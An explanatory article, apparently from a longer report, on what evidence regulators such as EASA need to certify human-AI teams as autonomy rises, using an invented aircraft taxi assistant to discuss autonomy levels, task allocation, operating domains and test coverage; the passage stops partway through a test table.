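# Certifying human-AI teams: what evidence is needed as the AI system gains autonomy

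## What is certified when a person and an AI system share a task

Certification is a formal decision by a public authority, or a body it recognises, that a product or operation meets stated safety requirements. Authorities have long certified machines and people separately, approving an aircraft type through one process and licensing its pilot through another. That separation works less well when a person shares a task with a machine-learning system, which engineers train on examples instead of writing out its rules. For example, a pilot may taxi while software watches for obstacles, a driver may let the car steer but remain responsible for where it goes, or a radiologist may read a scan on which a program has already marked suspicious areas.

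A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that share a task, however they divide it. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses "teaming" more narrowly in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper on machine learning (2024), for arrangements in which the AI system acts by itself while a person oversees it and can override it. Under either definition, someone has to decide what evidence would justify approving a team, and whether that evidence should concern the people, the AI system or the team as a whole.

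### Who certifies, and when

No single office certifies AI. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (National Academies, 2025) explains that US legislation often assigns safety duties to regulators sector by sector. For example, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration covers workplaces, including the robots in them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers motor vehicles. The European Union has a general law, the AI Act, but in a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) insists that the Act must work together with existing aviation rules and certification processes. An AI system that moves an aircraft is therefore still subject to aviation regulation.

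Regulators also differ in whose statement of conformity they accept. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/IEC 17000:2020, an international standard on conformity assessment. It defines an attestation, in wording reprinted in Gaia-X's *Attestation*, as a statement, based on a decision, that fulfilment of specified requirements has been demonstrated. The statement is called a declaration if the supplier issues it and a certification if an independent third party does. Neither is a legal guarantee by itself. The dictionary entry Electropedia's *first-party attestation* marks the term "self-certification" as deprecated because readers may confuse it with the work of certification bodies.

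American road regulation still uses the deprecated word. Federal law requires manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet the safety standards. NHTSA does not approve vehicles or issue approval stickers, but it has run its own compliance tests since 1968. Under type approval, the system in Europe and much of the rest of the world, an authority examines a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The American Automotive Policy Council, which represents US carmakers, calls type approval "verify-but-trust" and the American system "trust-but verify". It adds that many carmakers find the American system harder to satisfy because NHTSA can test any new vehicle, so a prudent manufacturer builds in a margin.

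That account comes from an interested party, though the mechanism makes sense for brakes or seat belts. It works poorly when the driver and the car share a task. NHTSA can obtain the car for a spot check, but not its future owners, with whatever habits they form after six months of hands-free motorway driving. If nobody gathers evidence about drivers before the sale, the next evidence will come from crash records.

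Who certifies a system is a separate matter from what evidence the applicant must provide. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a United Nations forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026, with common safety requirements and a shared method of validation. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a vendor's summary, describes two ways for countries to apply the same technical requirements. They can write them into national law and let makers self-certify or seek national approval, or they can use a parallel regulation, No. 185, which provides for international type approval with mutual recognition. Europe has a similar mixture within air traffic equipment, where some items need certification and others only a declaration. "Approval" can serve as a general term for all of these decisions.

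European aviation defines the scope of an approval in two ways. For equipment on board an aircraft, EASA cites an engineering definition of a system as a combination of inter-related items. For air traffic management, EU law defines a "functional system" as procedures, human resources and equipment together, and the authority approves a change to the whole system, so air traffic controllers are already part of what it approves. Pilots are covered separately, chiefly through licensing, training and the human-factors requirements on cockpit design.

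### The taxi assistant

Consider as an invented example a taxi assistant, an AI system that detects obstacles such as a baggage cart, a tow bar or another aircraft's wingtip while an aircraft taxis, or moves on the ground under its own power between gate and runway. Versions of the assistant differ in their level of autonomy, which is how far the system acts without a person's approval or attention.

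| Version | What the AI system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| A | Detects obstacles and warns | The pilot taxis, looks out and decides whether to brake |
| B | Detects obstacles, brakes and steers | The pilot monitors and can take over at any moment |
| C | Taxis the aircraft alone | A remote supervisor, away from the aircraft, acts on an alert |

The numbers, like the product, are invented. An obstacle appears in 1 of every 1,000 taxi movements. The AI system misses 1% of obstacles, and an unaided pilot misses 2%. Over a million movements, 1,000 obstacles would appear. The AI system alone would miss 10 of them, and the pilot alone would miss 20. Real miss rates would vary with the light, the airport and the kind of obstacle, and no real applicant would know them this precisely.

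Version B has a real counterpart in an experimental auto-taxi system that Boeing examined with EASA, which published it as a use case. The system recognizes the ground controller's spoken instructions, plans a route and shows it to the crew. Once the crew confirms the route and activates the system, it controls the thrust, brakes and nosewheel steering. The crew monitors throughout and can take control at any time.

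### Why the pair needs its own assessment

The assistant is the better detector in the invented figures, but this does not guarantee that the pilot and assistant together will do at least as well as the assistant alone. Whether they do is an empirical question, and experiments on human-AI teams do not support the assumption that they will.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 measured effects from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. This figure is a weak basis for judging a cockpit system, because the papers studied generative AI rather than obstacle detectors, and results varied so much between experiments that the average predicts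 little about any single application. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage. Still, the same team's 2024 meta-analysis, mostly of older kinds of AI, also found a shortfall (0.23). An applicant therefore has to provide evidence before assuming that a person and an AI system together perform as well as the better of the two alone.

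A study of nurses helps explain how the loss comes about. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about the patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted probability of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both prediction and annotations. Participants did 53 to 67% better than without help when the predictions were most correct, but 96 to 120% worse when the predictions were most misleading. The annotations might have helped them notice the misleading predictions, but made no significant difference.

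The algorithm struggled with some cases that the nurses handled easily when working alone, so the two seemed to complement each other. But when the nurses saw a misleading prediction, they got those easy cases wrong. This finding matters most for certification, because an assessor would have credited the nurses with a strength they lost when the prediction was misleading. Almost all the participants were students, they rated patients on a scale instead of treating them, and the percentages for the worst predictions don't show how often such predictions occur in a hospital. The researchers also advocate a testing method of their own, which the study showcases. Even with these limitations, separate tests of the nurses and the algorithm don't establish how well they perform together.

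For the taxi assistant, the pilot's 2% miss rate comes from pilots working without an assistant. That rate matters most for the 10 obstacles per million movements that the AI system misses, but it is least reliable there, because a pilot who has heard a correct warning every time may have stopped looking as hard. At a thousand taxi movements a year, a pilot would meet an obstacle that the assistant misses once a century, on average. The pilot and the assistant may also miss the same obstacles. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) describes the case in which person and model err on the same items. For example, a dark tow bar on wet asphalt at dusk is hard for both a camera and a person to see.

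Improving the AI component may not improve the team. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) cites a user study by Bansal and colleagues in which a better AI model lowered team performance. One plausible reason is that people learn where a system tends to fail, and an update can change where it fails. A software update could therefore pass every component test and still leave a worse team than the one the certifying authority approved.

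A person's presence is not evidence of anything until someone tests what that person does. EASA warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* describes drivers who mistake hands-free systems for self-driving ones. Some drivers distrust the system and switch it off, while others trust it too much and pay less attention to the traffic, although they are still legally the drivers.

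Team tests cannot replace tests of the machine alone. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) argues that the two answer different questions, and that a system such as a self-driving car needs robust testing by itself. The paper reserves team tests with real participants mainly for systems close to deployment, because they are slow and expensive. For example, a detector that misses a third of all obstacles can be rejected without testing it with pilots in a simulator.

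### What an assessor asks, and the argument that joins the answers

EASA suggests questions for authorities to ask applicants, most of them about the conditions of use, the person's role or the system's performance.

The authority wants to know the system's intended use, the limits of that use and any prohibited uses. Engineers call the conditions in which a system is designed to work its operational design domain. The taxi assistant's 1% applies to one such set of conditions, perhaps dry taxiways in daylight at airports with current maps. Someone would have to measure the figure for a snowy night separately.

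EASA asks whether the person's expected role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". That covers the alerts, the means of override, the training and who remains responsible for the decision. In version B, the pilot must notice when the system has not braked, work out why and stop the aircraft. This looks simple in a manual, but whether pilots can do it in the few seconds available still has to be established.

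To assess performance, the authority asks whether the tests cover normal, abnormal and borderline cases, and how the developers chose and labelled their data. The question about data is specific to machine learning, where no one can work out the system's behaviour by reading a list of written rules. The data it learned from therefore become part of the evidence for trusting it.

The limits on an AI system and the tasks of the person working with it depend on one another. Suppose the applicant finds that the assistant does badly at night and restricts it to daylight. Its measured performance improves, but somebody must now notice when dusk falls. In Boeing's auto-taxi design, the pilots determine whether environmental conditions suit the system. The restriction therefore gives the person a task with its own chance of error, which the applicant would miss by assessing the system and the person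 separately.

The safety case is meant to prevent this. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, defines it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a product is sufficiently safe. Regulators may ask for one in place of a single pass mark. For version B, the claim might be that a trained pilot supervising the assistant, in daylight at named airports, hits obstacles no more often than pilots do today. The detector's trials, the simulator sessions with pilots and the limits on use must all support that claim and cover the same conditions. If the detector did best in clear weather and the pilots did best in the first twenty minutes of a session, each result may be sound and the claim still unsupported. The new UN driving rules take the same approach. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), from Connected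 Automated Driving, summarises them as requiring the manufacturer to demonstrate that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

### Where the weight of evidence falls

The safety case differs for each version of the taxi assistant. EASA holds that the effort spent on assurance should match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI system, and that a tool may need no qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Version A seems close to that exemption, because the pilot still taxis and looks out. But the exemption depends on pilots continuing to look out when the assistant is also monitoring, so relaxing the demands on the software makes sense only with good evidence that they do.

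In version C nobody is looking out of the window. The remote supervisor acts on alerts, and an undetected obstacle produces none, so the applicant cannot count on the supervisor to catch any of the 10 misses per million movements. Something else has to deal with them, perhaps a second sensor of a different kind or a speed too low for the aircraft to do much damage. An assessor will want to know how good the detector is, what brings the aircraft to a safe state when the detector fails (its fallback) and where the aircraft may go. The UN rules for cars take a similar approach. Under the proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the manufacturer must show by virtual, track and real-world testing that the system can perform the entire driving task. European aviation is at an earlier stage. EASA (2026) first explored operations with a remote or absent end user in a proposed Issue 03 of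 its Concept Paper, which was open for comment until 12 August.

These considerations suggest that under supervised assistance, where a person monitors the AI system and can step in at any point, much of the evidence needed for approval is about people. As the AI system gains autonomy, more of the evidence must be about the system itself, its fallback and its operating limits. Evidence from aviation, roads and medicine can test this claim. It is most open to doubt at version B, where the pilot does very little of the taxiing but the approval still relies on that pilot for the one obstacle in a hundred that the system misses.

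## Dividing the task and assigning a level of autonomy

An applicant first writes down who does what. Under EASA's objectives, the applicant starts by listing the end users, the people who operate the system in service, with each person's role, responsibilities and expected training. The applicant then states the goals each user pursues with the system and the high-level tasks they perform together. A goal is a purpose, such as getting the aircraft safely to its gate, and a high-level task is a group of activities that serves the goal. Applicants should describe each task at the highest level at which person and system interact. For example, "monitor the taxi and override if necessary" is enough, while a list of brake settings is too detailed.

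Boeing's auto-taxi project shows that the list can extend beyond the main end users, who in this case are the two pilots. The engineers also identified everyone and everything that controls part of the operation, using System-Theoretic Process Analysis, a hazard-analysis method that models an operation as loops of commands and feedback. In this analysis, the pilots have to check that the system is using current airport maps, and airline staff have to load accurate ones. Those staff never touch the system while the aircraft is taxiing, but a mistake of theirs could send the aircraft down a closed taxiway even if the pilots supervise the system well.

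The applicant next breaks the high-level tasks into single tasks and assigns each one to a person or to the system. A task can pass from one to the other, but EASA does not let both have it at once. In its example of a descent, the AI system manages speed, while the pilot manages attitude and trim and does not touch the throttles.

This rule is awkward to apply to the taxi assistant, because in version B the pilot and the software both look out for obstacles. To follow it, the applicant has to list two tasks, one for the system to detect obstacles and brake, and one for the pilot to check that it has done so. An entry reading "crew and system maintain lookout" would hide the pilot's check, and the applicant might produce no evidence for it.

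### Allocation schemes and allocation patterns

In EASA's terms, the allocation scheme is the full set of tasks that could go to either the person or the system, and the allocation pattern is the set that the system holds at a given moment. For example, the scheme for an AI system that manages altitude might cover only flaps, thrust, the horizontal control surfaces and the autopilot's reference altitude. Under the same scheme, the system's pattern in cruise may be limited to adjusting speed to hold altitude, while in the initial climb it may also include controlling flaps and attitude.

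For version B, the scheme might cover detection, braking, steering and thrust. The system would perform all four on an open taxiway, but under the manual the pilot might take back braking and thrust at a runway crossing. The applicant records this division in the concept of operations, which describes who does what in normal and degraded operation. EASA assigns a higher level to systems that can change the division during operation in ways no manual specifies.

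### EASA's six levels

The levels build on *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), which divides what a machine can take over into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and carrying out the decision. Each function can be automated a little or a lot, so a system has four separate levels of automation. EASA kept the functions but gives each system a single level, based on what the system does and how much authority the person keeps. Authority here means the ability to make decisions without the other member's approval.

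| Level | What the AI system does | Person's authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1A, augmentation | Supports acquiring or analysing information | Full |
| 1B, assistance | Supports decision-making | Full |
| 2A, cooperation | Acts automatically on decisions that the person directs | Full |
| 2B, collaboration | Decides and acts automatically under the person's supervision | Partial |
| 3A, safeguarded automation | Decides and acts automatically; the person can override it when alerted | Limited, upon alerting |
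| 3B, non-supervised automation | Decides and acts automatically with no end user involved | None |

A system is 1B rather than 1A if it helps the person choose a course of action, even between only two options. In EASA's example, a program detects a radio frequency in a controller's instruction and suggests it to the pilot, who accepts or corrects it. Version A of the taxi assistant is close to the boundary. It would be 1A if it only showed a parked baggage cart as a symbol on a map. But it gives a warning during the taxi, which is in effect a prompt to brake, so it is 1B.

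The system starts to decide or act by itself at the step from 1B to 2A. EASA's overview has the end user carrying out every action at Level 1, but a later note allows some automatic action at that level and treats it as irrelevant to the classification. The frequency program stays at 1B even if it tunes the radio itself once the pilot accepts, while an assistant that configures the aircraft for an approach after the pilot has decided on it is 2A. The difference seems to be that the first automates a single setting and the second a sequence of actions, though the guidance does not state this.

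Version B is 2A because it brakes and steers while the pilot can override it at any moment. The pilot keeps full authority even though the assistant doesn't ask before braking, because EASA allows automatic decisions at 2A as long as the person monitors them fully and can reverse them, as when a pilot goes around after the system has chosen to land. Full authority at this level is therefore a veto, and its value depends on the pilot's chance of using it in time.

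Moving from 2A to 2B means moving from cooperation to collaboration. In cooperation, the system helps a person reach their own goal, following a pattern the designers set beforehand. In collaboration, the person and the system pursue a shared goal, share an understanding of the situation and reassign tasks as they go, which makes communication essential. EASA had no convincing industry example of this in 2024, so it invented Proxima, a virtual co-pilot for a large aircraft with a single human pilot. Proxima would talk with the pilot in ordinary language, watch for overload or incapacitation through cameras and sensors, and adjust its support accordingly.

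Version B would become 2B if it gained powers of that kind, but better obstacle detection alone would leave it at 2A. For example, if a controller changed the clearance while the pilot was dealing with a cabin problem, a 2B assistant could take over the replanning, choose to steer around a tow bar instead of stopping, tell the pilot why, and give the task back if the pilot objected.

At Level 3A, the person no longer follows every decision and intervenes only when alerted that safety requires it. EASA's example is an operator who oversees a fleet of drones and terminates one flight when an alarm sounds. Version C is 3A because it has a remote supervisor, and it would be 3B if nobody supervised it. EASA's more recent conference paper adds a Level 0 for systems that gather and analyse information without direct contact with an end user.

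### The higher level in doubt

An applicant who is unsure between two levels should assume the higher one. A system with several functions takes the highest level it reaches at full capability, but EASA warns against dividing the system into very small functions, some of which people were never meant to supervise.

Boeing's auto-taxi system reads the controller's clearance back over the radio without waiting for a pilot's approval. The published use case acknowledges that this gives the system 2B-type authority but still classes it as 2A, on the grounds that a system belongs at the level it matches most closely, even if it has one or two features of a higher level. That is hard to reconcile with the instruction to take the highest level. The instruction looks safer, because matching by overall resemblance lets an applicant discount the one function that could do harm. Here, a pilot can release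 a brake that the system has applied, but can correct a radio message only after the controller has heard it.

EASA's level is also static, whereas on many automation scales a system's level changes with the flight phase or when a component fails. EASA's level helps determine which evidence the applicant must produce during development, so it has to reflect the most the system can do. Version B therefore remains a 2A system at the runway crossing, even though the pilot is doing the braking there.

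### Where driving and medicine draw the line

For road vehicles, the engineering standards body SAE International defines six levels of driving automation in its standard J3016 (2021 edition). At Levels 1 and 2 the car steers, controls its speed or does both, and the driver watches the road throughout. The main break in the scale comes at Level 3. From that level up, the system does all the driving within its operational design domain, including watching the road, so the driver may stop monitoring. At Level 3 the driver must still respond to a request to take over. At Level 4 the system reaches a safe state without help, and at Level 5 it can do so anywhere a person could drive.

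Medicine has several schemes for classifying autonomy. The American Medical Association, which maintains the codes US doctors use to report procedures, distinguishes assistive, augmentative and autonomous software. Assistive software flags relevant data and augmentative software also analyses or measures them, but a physician interprets the results of both. Autonomous software reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician's concurrent involvement.

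Applying these schemes to a taxiing aircraft is only an analogy, but it shows where they disagree.

| Version | EASA | SAE J3016 | Medical scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1B | Level 0 | Assistive |
| B | 2A | Level 2 | No clear place |
| C | 3A | Level 3 or 4 | Autonomous |

SAE puts warnings and brief emergency braking at Level 0 because it counts only sustained control of the vehicle. EASA is stricter here because even a warning can influence a pilot's decision. SAE makes finer distinctions at the upper end, where Version C is Level 3 if the remote supervisor provides the fallback and Level 4 if the system does. That difference matters for the safety of people near the aircraft, but EASA puts both designs at 3A because each has a person available on alert. SAE's level also depends on which feature is engaged, so a car can change levels during a trip.

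The medical scheme describes who interprets the data but gives little indication of who then acts. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised a program that examines photographs of the retina and determines whether a patient with diabetes should see an eye specialist. No clinician has to read the photograph, so the program is autonomous under the medical scheme. Under EASA's criteria it would probably be 1B, with full human authority, because people carry out everything that follows. But that label omits the most important fact about the arrangement, which is that the family doctor who receives the result often cannot judge a retina and so has little basis for disagreeing.

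### What a single number hides

Bradshaw and colleagues (2013), in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, object to levels of autonomy altogether. They distinguish a machine's ability to manage without help from its freedom to act without permission, and argue that autonomy is not one quantity because a machine can have plenty of one and little of the other. They also reject the idea that a machine simply replaces a person in part of a job, because the machine changes the work that remains. The US Defense Science Board, in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), had already advised the Pentagon to give up levels of autonomy.

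EASA's own scale supports part of the objection. From 2A to 2B the system gains authority but also depends more on the person, since the two must now share a picture of the situation and negotiate tasks. From 2B to 3A the system gains authority again, and most of that exchange disappears. A scale that rises steadily from 1A to 3B does not show these changes in how the two work together. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues make a related point about air traffic management, arguing that safety "is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system" and depends on how the component interacts with other systems, people, procedures and circumstances.

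The argument for levels is that a regulator needs a threshold. Applicants have to know which requirements apply before they spend years on development, and two applicants with similar products should get the same answer. A detailed description of how pilot and software depend on each other cannot provide that answer unless someone also decides at what point the requirements change. EASA claims little more than this for its levels, which it calls a consistent reference across aviation domains, and the evidence required also depends on how severe a failure could be.

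The reply justifies using levels to sort applications, but it doesn't support an applicant who uses the level as evidence, for example by arguing that a system is low-risk because it is level 2A and the pilot has full authority. The allocation pattern and the task list are better places to record how people and machine depend on each other, and an assessor who doubts the level can check it against both.

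### The nominal supervisor

Suppose a manufacturer builds version C but replaces the remote supervisor with a pilot in the cockpit who is told to monitor it. The system's classification drops from 3A to 2A, although the software is the same. The lower level is right only if the pilot can actually intervene in every decision or action, which EASA calls a strong prerequisite for Level 2.

Whether a pilot can step in when automatic braking fails depends on how the system normally brakes, even if the pilot's assigned role stays the same. Boeing's use case gives 30 knots, about 15 m/s, as the usual maximum taxi speed. For a rough calculation, assume that the brakes can slow the aircraft by at most 2 m/s², and that a pilot needs three seconds to notice that the system has not braked and to act. If the system normally waits until it needs maximum braking, it starts about 60 metres from the obstacle.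 The aircraft travels 46 metres in three seconds, and the pilot would then need more than four times the braking available. If the system normally brakes at 1 m/s², it starts about 119 metres away. After the same delay, the pilot would need only 1.6 m/s² and could stop in time.

A manufacturer still has reasons to keep the nominal pilot. EASA's guidance for Level 3 was still only a proposal in the summer of 2026, so a 2A label offers a better-known route to approval. The end user also remains accountable for the operation at Level 2, which leaves a pilot answering for collisions that he or she had no time to prevent. The label would also lead the applicant to gather evidence on how well pilots monitor, even though the aircraft's safety would depend almost entirely on the detector.

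J3016 offers some protection here because its levels depend on what the manufacturer designed the feature to do. A prototype designed for Level 4 stays at Level 4 while a test driver supervises it. But if the manufacturer declares from the start that a driver will supervise, the feature is classified as Level 2, however little the driver can do in practice. A better safeguard would be to treat the level as provisional until trials show that people can intervene in the time the design allows.

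That time also varies with where the aircraft is. Boeing's use case gives 10 knots as the limit in turns. At that speed, a system that brakes at the gentler rate would start braking only 13 metres from the obstacle, and the aircraft would travel 15 metres in the pilot's three seconds. The pilot therefore has time to use a veto on the straight but not in a turn, unless the designers make the system brake earlier in turns or keep it out of them.

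## Defining the conditions in which the team may operate

Before relying on a limit such as keeping the taxi assistant out of tight turns, an applicant has to write the limit down, test within it and make sure that someone or something notices when the aircraft exceeds it. Under EASA's objective CO-04, the concept of operations, which already records the division of tasks, must also set out the operating limits and the assumptions behind them.

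Much of the document consists of scenarios written from the user's perspective. EASA defines a scenario as a sequence of actions that responds to a triggering event in a given context and serves one of the user's tasks. In version B, for example, a baggage cart rolls onto the taxiway, the system brakes, and the pilot checks that the aircraft is slowing. EASA also wants scenarios for degraded modes, in which the system does not perform as expected. The applicant has to write down who does what if the system does not brake for the cart, or if ice covers the camera lens.

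EASA leaves the method to the applicant. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) adapts a general engineering standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148. The applicant describes the current system, justifies the change, describes the new system, allocates the tasks and then writes the scenarios. Starting with the current system is sensible, because claiming that version B is as safe as taxiing today requires describing how pilots taxi today. The paper applies the method to only one case, a collision-avoidance program, so the method is little more than a reasonable template.

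One system can need several concepts of operations. Boeing and EASA assessed two for the same machine-learning taxi system, both with pilots overseeing it. The aircraft type also matters. Graham Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing demonstrated automated taxiing on a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine turboprop. Sensors sit lower on a Caravan than they would on an airliner, and its wings are much shorter, so good results on one do not necessarily carry over to the other.

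### The system's domain and the component's domain

EASA uses two terms for operating conditions. The operational domain (OD) covers the whole system and includes weather, geography and operating limits. The operational design domain (ODD) covers only the component that contains the machine-learning model. It is more detailed because engineers use it to decide which data to collect for training and testing. Under objective DA-03, the applicant defines the ODD's parameters and traces each one to its counterpart in the OD, if it has one.

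With invented limits, the two might look like this for version B.

| Parameter | OD of the whole system | ODD of the obstacle detector |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | 400 m or more | 600 m or more |
| Surface | No snow or ice | Light snow included |
| Speed | Up to 30 knots | Up to 30 knots |
| Camera | Not listed | Clear lens, little blur from vibration |

The detector's visibility range is narrower than the OD's because its performance falls off in haze. EASA allows this, but the aircraft may then taxi in visibility of 400 to 600 metres, where the detector isn't designed to work. The applicant has to specify who is responsible for taxiing in those conditions, and the simplest option is for the pilot to switch the assistant off and taxi by hand. The detector's surface range is wider than the OD's, which EASA permits as an exception when the extra data improve the model. The OD doesn't include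 the camera limits because they matter only to the detector.

A separate range for each parameter is often not enough, since the safe range of one may depend on the value of another. EASA calls such interdependent ranges correlated ranges. For example, an applicant might allow 30 knots in clear air but only 15 when visibility is below 800 metres. The review under objective DA-07 covers these dependencies, and EASA wants experts in both the wider system and the component to check them.

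Applicants also have to identify edge cases, which are rare on one parameter, and corner cases, which are rare on several at once. They should also list any corner cases that cannot happen, so that nobody wastes tests on them. Applicants need to be equally careful about what the domain excludes. "Dry or wet taxiways", for example, does not make clear whether slush or spilled de-icing fluid is included. It is safer to treat any condition the applicant has not listed as outside the domain.

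### What the road standards add

Road engineers developed the ODD first, and the University of Warwick (2024) described its widespread adoption in aviation and shipping as a recent achievement. But the term changed meaning as it spread. Werner and colleagues point out that the road sector's ODD describes the conditions for the whole system, which EASA calls the OD. A carmaker and an aircraft maker may therefore submit different things under the name "ODD".

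The road standards offer a common structure for defining operating conditions. ISO 34503, published in 2023, arranges them in a hierarchy with three main branches. Scenery covers roads, junctions and structures; environmental conditions include weather, light and connectivity; and dynamic elements are the surrounding traffic and the vehicle's own motion. An engineer works down each branch, for instance from weather to rainfall to a permitted rate of rain.

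A shared hierarchy makes omissions easier to see. If two applicants fill in the same structure and one leaves out connectivity, an assessor can ask why. The taxi assistant could use most of the hierarchy, with taxiways in place of roads and tugs in place of cars, but none of the three branches describes the driver. That is reasonable for a car that needs no driver, but a car at SAE Level 2 depends on one constantly.

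### Conditions that concern the people

Airliners routinely cruise on autopilot with two pilots on board, and authorities accept this. Some manufacturers and airlines want to let one pilot manage the cruise alone while the other rests, and eventually to fly with a single pilot. EASA commissioned a study of both ideas, led by the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. Pilots' representatives say in Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now* that the study's final report clearly indicates the single-pilot concept is not ready.

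Pilots have jobs at stake in the question of single-pilot operation, and "not ready" is a weaker finding than "dangerous". But an applicant has to demonstrate safety, so a lack of evidence is enough for a refusal. The autopilot, aircraft, route and weather could be the same with one pilot or two, but a lone pilot has no colleague in the cockpit to notice an error or take over if the pilot falls ill. A list of physical conditions alone would not distinguish the acceptable two-pilot arrangement from the single-pilot one.

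A team's operating conditions therefore have to include people. For version B, an applicant might propose these.

| Condition | Invented limit | How anyone knows it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Simulator session with undetected obstacles in the past year | Airline records |
| Workload | At most one other task while monitoring | Cockpit procedure |
| Staffing | Two pilots seated, one assigned to monitor | Cockpit procedure |
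| Time on task | 15 minutes of unbroken monitoring | Timer in the system |
| Time to react | At least 3 seconds | Calculation from speed and braking |

Workload is the hardest operating condition to enforce. The airline can forbid pilots to take on a second extra task, but an air traffic controller may call while the pilot is already reading a checklist, and no instrument on the aircraft will record that the limit was exceeded. An applicant who cannot enforce the workload limit should test pilots beyond it.

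The earlier braking example leads to a general formula for the time to react. Let *v* be the aircraft's speed, *a* the deceleration the system normally uses and *m* the most the brakes can provide. If the system fails to brake, the pilot has

*t* = (*v*/2) × (1/*a* − 1/*m*) seconds.

To leave the pilot three seconds in a 10-knot turn on a dry taxiway, the system would have to brake at no more than 0.6 m/s². A wet surface also shortens the pilot's time. If *m* falls from 2 to 1.2 m/s² while the system still brakes at 1 m/s², at 30 knots the pilot has 1.3 seconds instead of 3.9. Braking at no more than about 0.8 m/s² would restore the three seconds. Human reaction time thus sets the limit on the system's braking, which is a correlated range that depends on speed and surface.

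People can also be part of the component's ODD. EASA notes that data sets may need to reflect differences among users, such as their accents when a system processes speech. Boeing's system acts on spoken taxi clearances, so the conditions its speech recognition must handle include ground controllers' accents and their habit of shortening phrases when busy.

### Detecting an exit

EASA asks for several automatic checks on whether the operation has exceeded its limits. Under EXP-05, the system monitors whether its inputs are within the ODD in both range and distribution. The range check is simple. If the ODD specifies a minimum brightness, for example, software can measure each image's brightness and compare it with the limit.

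The distribution check is harder because an image can have ordinary brightness and sharpness and still be unlike anything in the training data, for instance if fire-fighting foam covers the taxiway. Engineers can build a separate discriminator that scores how unusual an input is compared with the training data. The system then treats any input that scores above a set threshold as outside its operational design domain.

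Under EXP-06, the system's outputs must stay within set performance limits. For example, if a parked cart seems to jump forty metres between two images, that indicates a fault even if both images look normal. EXP-07 requires the system to monitor whether its confidence in an output is high enough. Confidence is a poor safeguard by itself, because neural networks sometimes give confident answers to inputs unlike any in their training data. EASA also wants the results of all three checks recorded so that investigators and designers can examine them later.

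If exits from the ODD are rare, most of a monitor's alarms may be false. Suppose that 0.5% of a million taxi movements leave the ODD, and that a monitor catches 90% of those exits and gives a false alarm on 2% of the other movements. It would catch 4,500 exits, miss 500 and raise 19,900 false alarms, which is more than four in five of all its alarms. Pilots would soon learn to expect alarms to be false. Raising the alarm threshold would reduce false alarms, but the monitor would miss more exits.

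The response to an exit should depend on who is available to take control. A landing-guidance system in EASA's use cases disables its output when it detects unfamiliar images or high uncertainty. That is suitable when a pilot is flying the approach and using the system only for guidance. In version B, where the system is steering, a sudden shutdown would leave the aircraft rolling at up to 30 knots with nobody in control. The assistant should warn the pilot early, slow the aircraft and keep steering until the pilot has taken over. EASA's EXP-19 requires timely information about unsafe conditions, and EXP-18 requires training in how to use it.

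The system has to warn the pilot before conditions reach the detector's limit. If the detector needs at least 600 metres of visibility and fog is reducing visibility by 100 metres a minute, a warning at 800 metres gives the pilot two minutes. Dusk is even easier to anticipate. But a sudden change, such as mud on the lens, leaves no time for an early warning, so the applicant has to show that the aircraft can cope while the pilot responds.

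The remote supervisor in version C is not watching when the exit occurs and cannot respond immediately, because they must first open a video feed and work out where the aircraft is. The system must therefore bring the aircraft to a safe state before it sends the alert. The supervisor can then decide whether to restart the taxi or call a tug.

If nobody supervises the aircraft, the system also has to choose what to do next. Stopping is usually safe on a taxiway but not on an active runway. Before each runway crossing, the system therefore has to establish that conditions will hold until the aircraft reaches the far side. If it can't, it has to wait. The decision to start taxiing also needs an automatic check of conditions along the route, because nobody judges the weather beforehand.

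### Covering 1,024 combinations with 16 tests

Once the applicant has set the limits, testers have to cover the conditions inside them. Suppose the applicant for version B picks five parameters with four values each.

- Light: day, low sun, dusk, floodlit night
- Surface: dry, damp, wet, puddled
- Obstacle: cart, tow bar, wingtip, person
- Place: straight, turn, runway crossing, apron
- Pilot's other task: none, radio call, checklist, new clearance

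Five parameters with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations. Testing each of them once with a pilot in a simulator would be expensive, and one run of each would still provide little information about error rates. Testers often settle for pairwise coverage, in which every value of each parameter appears at least once with every value of every other parameter. The five parameters form 10 pairs with 16 combinations of values each, or 160 in total. One test covers 10 of these, so at least 16 tests are necessary, and the arrangement below uses exactly 16.

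| Light | Dry | Damp | Wet | Puddled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day | cart, straight, none | tow bar, crossing, new clearance | wingtip, apron, radio call | person, turn, checklist |
| Low sun | tow bar, turn, radio call | cart, apron, checklist | person, crossing, none | wingtip, straight, new clearance |
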